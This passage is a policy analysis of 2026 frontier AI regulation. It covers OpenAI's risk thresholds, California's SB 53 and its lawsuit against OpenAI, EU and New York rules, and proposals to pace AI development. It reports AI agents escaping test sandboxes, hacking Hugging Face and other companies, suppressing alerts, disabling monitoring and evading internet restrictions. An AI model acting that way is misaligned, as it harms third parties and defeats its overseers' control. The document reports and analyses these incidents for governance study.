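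Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It argued that if the rule was unclear, the company should have fixed it before the release.

OpenAI's defence is hard to reconcile with how it handled the model's cybersecurity risk. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "High" threshold in cybersecurity, but was treating it as "High" anyway. It couldn't measure either hacking ability or autonomy with confidence, yet it assumed the worse case for hacking and relied on its experts to assume the better case for autonomy. That may have been the right call on the evidence, which outsiders haven't seen, but a company that is uncertain about both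 abilities needs a reason to be cautious about only one. California's Attorney General, asked about the case, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Had OpenAI's models reached "Critical"?

The argument resumed in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A "Critical" rating in cybersecurity would have obliged the company to halt development. Several experts told the same reporter that the models involved seemed to qualify (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). The models had found an unknown flaw, escaped a locked-down test environment and attacked another company over a weekend without a person directing them. Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed the designation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this didn't count, the company had to explain how the threshold worked.

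Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the definition favoured "Critical" but saw how OpenAI might contest it. The definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and those used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe, such as a flaw that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. A new attack strategy against a well-defended target can also meet the definition, so the rating could also depend on how new the strategy was and how good the defences were. OpenAI had most of the facts needed to answer these questions, but its spokesperson did not address whether the models met the standard. The spokesperson promised a technical report after a review overseen by the company's Safety and Security Committee.

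Johnston also returned to the February dispute. Whatever GPT-5.3-Codex could do, he said, the model that hacked Hugging Face clearly had long-range autonomy, so the safeguards should have been in place. Outsiders had raised an awkward question but could not make OpenAI answer it. The company later gave a "Critical" rating to Astra, a model that had taken no part in the break-in.

### California's SB 53

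California's Senate Bill 53 requires the developers it covers to publish and follow their own frameworks, though they choose what goes into them (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Fortune (2026) gives the law's threshold as $500 million in annual revenue. Nolan's July article, published after the law took effect, is therefore only partly right to call the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment, not a legal requirement.

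Companies covered by California's SB-53 also have to publish a report with each new frontier model. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), they must send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services and report critical safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It prohibits misleading statements about compliance and protects whistleblowers, who are probably best placed to notice that a company has skipped a test.

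The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* now sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a company that breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The maximum for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers, and less than 0.002% of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in one round. Repeated violations could add up, and a finding that a company had broken its safety promises might hurt it more through lost customers and recruits than the fines would. But the fine alone would still be very small for a company deciding whether to delay a major model.

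A law that enforces whatever a company has written also gives a careful company more promises to break. OpenAI's promise to halt at "Critical" creates a legal risk that Amazon and xAI avoided by publishing policies with no conditions for halting development. A general counsel reading SB 53 would advise vague promises, and OpenAI's claim that its wording was ambiguous shows how vagueness can also help a company later. The law also requires little. Johnston described the legal minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

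A company can also choose which document is legally binding. Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, to meet its statutory duties. If that is its framework under SB 53, the penalty for breaking one's own framework presumably does not cover a promise made only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, although the ban on misleading statements might.

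SB 53 does little to help outsiders see a breach in the first place. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed an earlier draft, which would have required yearly third-party audits of compliance from 2030. The enacted law has no such audits. (In November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed auditing among his principles for new legislation.)

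### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which GovAI counts among the laws built on company frameworks, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a developer that broke it repeatedly could pay somewhat more than in California.

The European Union's AI Act has required frontier developers to adopt a policy of this kind since August 2025. The Code of Practice sets out one voluntary way to comply. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office access to their framework and each update, and explain what changed and why, so a regulator can follow revisions in more detail than the public can. Breaking the framework would help the European Commission argue that a developer had neglected its duty under the Act to reduce serious risks, though it isn't a separate offence. Since August 2026, the Commission has been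 able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. A fine of that size could plausibly change a decision about when to release a model.

### California sues OpenAI

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026, a month after the break-in, it asked California to extend the law. An expert quoted by Fortune thought the request might also hinder competitors. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had meanwhile opened a formal investigation. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced the subpoena on 30 September, and Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

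The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. If so, OpenAI couldn't see the failure, and neither could an outside reader of its policy. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that, as Bonta noted, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

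The company also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta wants much more detail, and says in his complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company had engaged constructively with the office, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. He thought the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory had found. In November, even with its subpoena powers, the state was still arguing with OpenAI about what had happened before and after July.

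The suit claims unfair competition and public nuisance, both under laws much older than SB 53. Unfair competition covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the state could use that claim to argue that a company broke another statute. The penalty requested under it is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control once against both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, but it would be far larger if the court counted every misled customer. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and wants a judge to order it to change how it works, which may matter more than the money.

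California could make the same nuisance claim against a company that had never written a framework. It argues that unsafe testing endangers a considerable number of people and that the potential harm outweighs the testing's social value. The deception claim depends on what OpenAI promised, but only as evidence of what the public believed. No court has ruled on either claim.

Private groups have also gone to court. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies over incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. Only the Attorney General may sue for SB 53's penalty, so the non-profits too rely on the unfair competition law and ask for a court order.

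How hard a state will press such cases is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI despite this benefit to the state. Federal policy could also get in the way. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* notes that President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety.

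### A promise can be edited

SB 53 lets a company rewrite the framework that binds it. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law doesn't define the term. So a company could work under new rules for up to a month before the public can read them. Anthropic's first policy was stricter, because it required the company to publish changes before they took effect.

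On 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 came into force, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. It published the new text and its reasons, which is all the law would have required even if the old policy had been its legal framework. If it had kept the promise, met the conditions for a pause and carried on training, the Attorney General might have had a case. The same applies to OpenAI's commitment to halt at "Critical". While the commitment remains in its policy, breaking it can be an offence, and OpenAI would have to explain any change publicly, which is more than anyone could demand in 2023.

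The same law would also help enforce a growth cap. If a developer committed in its framework to growing its largest training run by no more than 3x a year, the Attorney General could subpoena chip and data centre records and compare the actual growth with the limit, without having to show that a model was dangerous or settle what an ambiguous sentence meant. But the developer could raise the limit to 5x, as long as it published its justification within 30 days. Legislators could prevent this only by writing the limit into the law.

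## Why did companies turn to limits on pace in 2026?

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked Congress to limit by law how soon a company may use a new model to build more capable ones. He was not asking for a cap on compute growth. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers agree on shared limits to capability. Both companies had relied on capability thresholds since 2023, but for much of the second half of 2026 they had halted or delayed parts of their own work, usually for reasons that no written threshold covered.

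### The slowdowns of 2026

| When | What the company slowed, and for how long | Stated reason | Did a written threshold cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After July's break-in | OpenAI paused some training | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face | No |
| From 7 August | OpenAI paused any work on Astra that fell short of its strictest security standard, until the work met it | It couldn't rule out that Astra was "Critical" in cybersecurity | Largely |
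| September | OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards | Safety and security work, after its agents had overstepped their limits | No |
| 28 September | OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, with no new date | Unauthorised behaviour by the model | No |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks | To meet a higher standard of safety | Probably not |
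| Announced 30 November | Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, with no end date | To let safeguards keep up with development | Probably not |

OpenAI's August halt comes closest to a threshold working as its designers intended. The company's framework required it to stop developing a "Critical" model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI acted before it was sure Astra had reached that level. But work on Astra that already met the security standard continued. The halt also came less than three weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which had led it to pause other training.

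The September halt was broader. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models so that it could do safety and security work, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The Associated Press linked the decision to agents that had probed US government websites. The Press Trust of India instead attributed it to an agent that had got round restrictions on its internet access during a training run. Later that month, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

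In September, OpenAI was worried that models were doing things nobody had authorised, but its framework had no category for this. The three categories it tracked all concerned models' capabilities, and a model well below every threshold could still act without authorisation.

KTVU lists intrusions by models from Anthropic, Google and Meta as well as OpenAI. After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Google disclosed in September, only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Meta blamed a misconfigured test for giving its Muse model access to the internet. All four companies had been testing their models, as capability thresholds require, and the tests themselves caused the damage, so more frequent testing wouldn't obviously have helped.

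Anthropic's delay in November did not follow an incident, according to Amodei. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes him as saying that the company acted "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He also said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had also pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

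On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Its policy requires a delay after that point only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its close rivals are careful. Amodei wrote that month that America's leading developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so he would have found it hard to claim a clear lead. Anthropic waited even though its policy probably didn't oblige it to.

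It used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Mathur adds that it set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and began replacing outside software with its own. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Outsiders can't say how much of this would have happened without the delay, but this kind of work takes calendar time, and a company racing to start a training run tends to put it off.

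Six weeks is a meaningful delay. If effective compute grows 14x a year, it grows by about 35% in six weeks. On the standard estimate of progress in methods, capping raw compute growth at 3x a year would also delay a developer by roughly six weeks for each 4x step in effective compute. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose about 7% when trading opened after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). That is one day's trading in a new stock, so it is weak evidence of how investors would react to a longer delay.

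Less is public about the pause in releases. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Anthropic wanted safety and security measures to keep up with development. The company had released Claude Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, so by 30 November the pause had done it little harm.

### From publishing policies to slowing down

In the six months or so before Amodei's proposal, people at the leading companies gradually moved from asking for transparency to asking for a limit on speed. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that state laws requiring developers to describe their safety practices had been useful, but that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" because AI was advancing so fast. It warned that automated research could amplify other dangers, such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

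In July, employees of the leading laboratories published an open letter, quoted by the AI Futures Project, that asked governments to support joint work between countries on ways "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not yet ask anyone to slow down. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories included Amodei, four of his co-founders and OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain. Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company and cited its own research on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build their own successors.

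The AI Futures Project defines pacing the frontier as moderating when developers in a given place produce AIs above a specified level of capability. A cap on compute growth similarly sets the earliest year in which anyone may train a model of a given size.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported his warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. The essay had a plan in three steps:

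- Companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with much the same access as its employees.
- Democratic governments and the industry would govern the pace of AI together.
- The United States would seek agreement with China on AI safety, while keeping its controls on chip exports.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. OpenAI promised evaluators too. Neither Altman nor Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a number for the pace.

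On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei later wrote that it encouraged steps across the industry similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord was closer to the first part of his plan than to the second, because an auditor can tell a company that it is breaking its rules without making it slow down.

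Anthropic made the most direct admission that thresholds might not be enough in a 19 October update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company said policies aimed at stopping the deployment of dangerous models may also need to address the pace of development. Anthropic aimed to publish a framework on pace by 15 January 2027, and promised an explanation if it decided not to. It also planned to publish a proposal by 15 December on government support for embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence. The update came three years after Anthropic's first policy, and Paul Christiano had recommended in October 2023 that governments pair rules about what models can do with rules about speed.

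METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace in a year strengthened the case for limiting pace as well as setting thresholds. A threshold policy depends on people having time to test a model, interpret the results and build safeguards before the next model arrives. If AI speeds up research, that time shrinks unless testing and safety work speed up as much.

Some safety testing does speed up. Anthropic says in the same October roadmap that it built an automated system to look for ways around the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three classifier generations. It took one or two days, while the human competitions had taken weeks or months. But that task has a clear measure of success. A laboratory trial of whether a model helps novices do dangerous biology still takes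 as long as the novices need to do the work.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November and proposed legislation with five parts: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

The first two would turn much of a responsible scaling policy into law and give the government a veto. A company would assess the risks from a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security before training the model or using it internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the model. Mathur reports that regulators could then block a commercial release, or even internal training and use, if they judged the risk unacceptable. This would be a large change from California's SB 53, which lets a developer write its own framework and decide for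 itself whether a model is safe.

Embedded evaluators would check whether a company's safety practices match its account of them, but early experience shows how hard that is. METR freely published its overall conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. Outside readers therefore have to take most of METR's reasons on trust, though METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether the conclusions depended on it. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about how to read it.

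The other two parts concern speed. Amodei called full recursive self-improvement, in which AI creates the next model without people taking part, "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company. He thought current systems couldn't do this but systems in the near future might.

He still rejected a general halt. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Pacing and pausing differ in degree, since a company that waits long enough has paused. The distinction matters politically because someone can support a slower race without saying when, or whether, it should end.

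### How the waiting period works

A waiting period is a fixed time in which a company may not use a new model to help build more capable ones. Anthropic has begun testing a 14-day wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile but detailed account of the essay, describes the rule as covering any newly trained model that advances the frontier, with an exemption for safety research. Amodei suggested that Congress require 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend the wait. He compared the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which absorbs neutrons to keep a chain reaction from running away. People would use the time to study the model before it helped build its successor.

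The rule makes each model generation wait before it can produce the next. Even if building a model took no time, the number of generations in a year couldn't exceed 365 divided by the length of the wait in days, which gives 26 for a 14-day wait, 6 for 60 days and 4 for 90 days. The rule doesn't limit how much better each generation is than the last. The table shows the gain in effective compute per generation that would compound to 3x a year, the growth cap used in earlier examples, and to 81x a year, Anthropic's illustration of progress at a dangerous double speed.

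| Waiting period | Most generations in a year | Gain per generation that adds up to 3x a year | Gain per generation that adds up to 81x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 1.04x | 1.18x |
| 60 days | 6 | 1.20x | 2.08x |
| 90 days | 4 | 1.32x | 3x |

Even the longest wait allows four generations a year. If each has three times the effective compute of the one before, effective compute grows 81x a year (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). So a waiting period can't replace a growth cap, but adding one to a cap would prevent a developer from using its whole yearly allowance in a quick burst of self-improvement.

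The rule has a small effect while people do most of the work of building models and a large one if machines take it over, which fits the comparison with a control rod. Suppose each generation takes 100 days to build once the previous one is available to help. A developer would get through 3.7 generations a year with no wait, 3.2 with a 14-day wait, 2.3 with a 60-day wait and 1.9 with a 90-day wait. If automation cut building time to 10 days, the same developer could get through 36 generations a year with no wait, but only 15, 5 or 4 with those waits.

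A company also keeps working with its older models during the wait. If a new model would make research 20% faster, a 14-day wait loses a little over two days of progress, and a 90-day wait loses 15. If the new model would double the speed of research, the losses are 7 days and 45. Anthropic loses little by waiting now, which helps explain why it could adopt the rule alone.

Older models can also weaken the rule. The arithmetic counts a single chain in which each model helps to build the next, but a developer could run two chains side by side and start a new model whenever either was free. It would then produce more models than the table allows, without making either chain longer. The definition of a model that "advances the frontier" also has loopholes. A company might split one large improvement into several small updates and argue that none advanced the frontier, or it might save up its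 improvements and release one very large step after each wait. A law would need to define a new model precisely, and Anthropic's trial may at least show which cases are difficult.

### OpenAI's shared limits

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, he proposed that developers commit not to cross common limits on capability until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would track progress mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text on average. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

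Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures as a first step, although doing so showed competitors where the company stands. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports a log-perplexity on OpenAI's main test data of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Powerful abilities in hacking and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been giving its systems. Pachocki expects further abilities of that importance between 0.68 and 0.7. Going from 0.76 to 0.7 is a drop of about 0.06, which is smaller than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

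Log-perplexity is the loss that scaling laws describe. Anthropic's first policy used a model's loss on unseen data to estimate its effective compute, so a limit on perplexity would work much like a fixed ceiling on effective compute, which a developer could approach as fast as it liked. OpenAI's proposal is therefore a limit on size, with a promise to raise it once developers reach a specified safety milestone. That condition comes from responsible scaling. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the tools that read a model's written step-by-step reasoning for signs of trouble.

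He acknowledged the measure's weaknesses. Developers train and test on different data, so their figures aren't comparable until they agree on a method. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular task. Reasoning step by step makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a limit on perplexity misses the same post-training gains as a cap on compute does. Nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach.

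Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) points out that the essay doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it would take effect. That is a slow start given Pachocki's reason for urgency, which is that AI might produce a flood of fundamental advances in pre-training as early as 2027, faster than monitoring could improve.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea to superintelligence. They wanted limits on how far AI may surpass people, which developers could raise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Anews reports that they called for common standards partly because OpenAI's September halt had put it at a disadvantage to its rivals. Common standards would let a company be careful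 without falling behind.

In May 2023, OpenAI suggested a yearly limit on growth in AI capability but gave no way to measure that growth. By 2026 it had a possible measure but no longer proposed a yearly limit.

### The new limits beside a growth cap

| | Growth cap on raw compute | Waiting period | OpenAI's shared limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The size of the largest training run in each year | How soon a new model may help to build more capable ones | How capable a model may be before monitoring improves |
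| Who sets it | Developers by agreement, or legislators | Anthropic for its own trial; Congress, if it passes a law | Developers by agreement |
| What outsiders can check | Records of chips and power, which give an upper limit | Little without access to internal records | Little until developers share test data and methods |
| What escapes it | Better methods, and post-training if the cap doesn't count it | Safety research, work by older models, and the size of each step | Speed below the limit, and gains from step-by-step reasoning |

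The rows on checking and on what escapes matter most in the comparison. An inspector enforcing a waiting period would have to know which model wrote each piece of code and on what day. Companies could keep such records, since the models run on their own computers, but METR's experience suggests that they would hesitate to publish them. Embedded evaluators might be able to check compliance without publication, and the waiting period probably depends on them.

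The exemption for safety research could be a problem because, like OpenAI's 2023 exemption for "safety-enhancing development", it depends on telling safety work apart from other development. A new model that improves Anthropic's monitoring software during the 14 days is plainly doing safety work, but one that makes training more reliable, so that the next model follows instructions better, may be doing both kinds of work. Without the exemption, though, the newest model couldn't help people study its own dangers, which would defeat the purpose of the wait.

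A waiting period adds delays directly to the loop in which AI improves its own methods, which a cap on the growth of raw compute doesn't address. It also doesn't require an estimate of how fast methods are improving, because people only need a calendar once they agree on what counts as a new model.

### Objections to slowing down, and to slowing down so little

Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends. He responds in The Straits Times that even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. That is true, but two weeks is too short for most of the testing the wait is meant to allow. Anthropic's teams had found even three months between rounds of tests too short.

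The rule is also voluntary. Anthropic wrote it and can change it, as it changed its promise to pause. Critics on the safety side had more general doubts about the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a list by Nathan Calvin of Encode of Anthropic's actions that are hard to reconcile with slowing down, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team to design its own chips, and heavy spending on computing to speed up its research. Amodei answered with his own list, including support for SB 53, very strict filtering of biology questions and the delayed release of Mythos. Neither list shows whether the company would hold back when it mattered. But Calvin's is more relevant to pace, because a growth cap would slow a developer that is buying compute on that scale, while a waiting period would not.

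On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Nolan reports that one speaker was Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. People who think any AI able to build its successor is too dangerous believe that a delay between generations would regulate something that should be prohibited.

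Mowshowitz wanted Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant developer joined it. If Amodei objects only because authoritarian states would carry on, an agreement that included those states would answer his objection, and the disagreement is about diplomacy. If he would still object, he should say that the benefits of AI or his confidence in safety outweigh the case for stopping. Mowshowitz also doubted that mandatory tests would have much effect, since the major laboratories already test their models, and thought evaluators had not received the full access companies had promised.

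Industry critics objected to the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, argued that Amodei spent pages on making AI safe and none on the officials who would hold a kill switch over it, and that rules for a few rich companies would let those companies write the rules and shut others out. Freedom Bunker quotes him. The worry about incumbents is reasonable, since Anthropic and OpenAI would both benefit from a law that fixed the current order. The worry about a single regulator is weaker, because Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and courts to keep holding companies liable for harm. (Calvin had complained that an earlier draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden significant parts of state law.)

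Rivals may gain from any delay that they don't share. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are so close together, and put their lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. If a 90-day wait imposed only in the United States set progress back by 90 days, it would use up a quarter to a half of that lead. But the earlier arithmetic suggests the setback would be much smaller while people still do most of the research.

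Google showed no sign of slowing. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". It had signed the White House accord and discussed a joint safety body with OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta signed the accord too, but Mark Zuckerberg had rejected industry-wide coordination in September. He cited Meta's delay of its own Muse model over safety and security concerns as evidence that each company can decide for itself. OpenAI, which had halted more of its work than any of the others, now disagreed, arguing that a company that stops alone puts itself at a disadvantage.

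President Trump has been the largest obstacle to a law. In September, CBS News quoted him as saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on the day he signed the accord he promised never to "stifle" AI. Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to pass Amodei's waiting period over a veto. A state could act first, since California and New York already regulate the same developers. But Trump's 2025 order is meant to block state laws on AI safety, and one state's waiting period would have to cover research that a company can do in another state.
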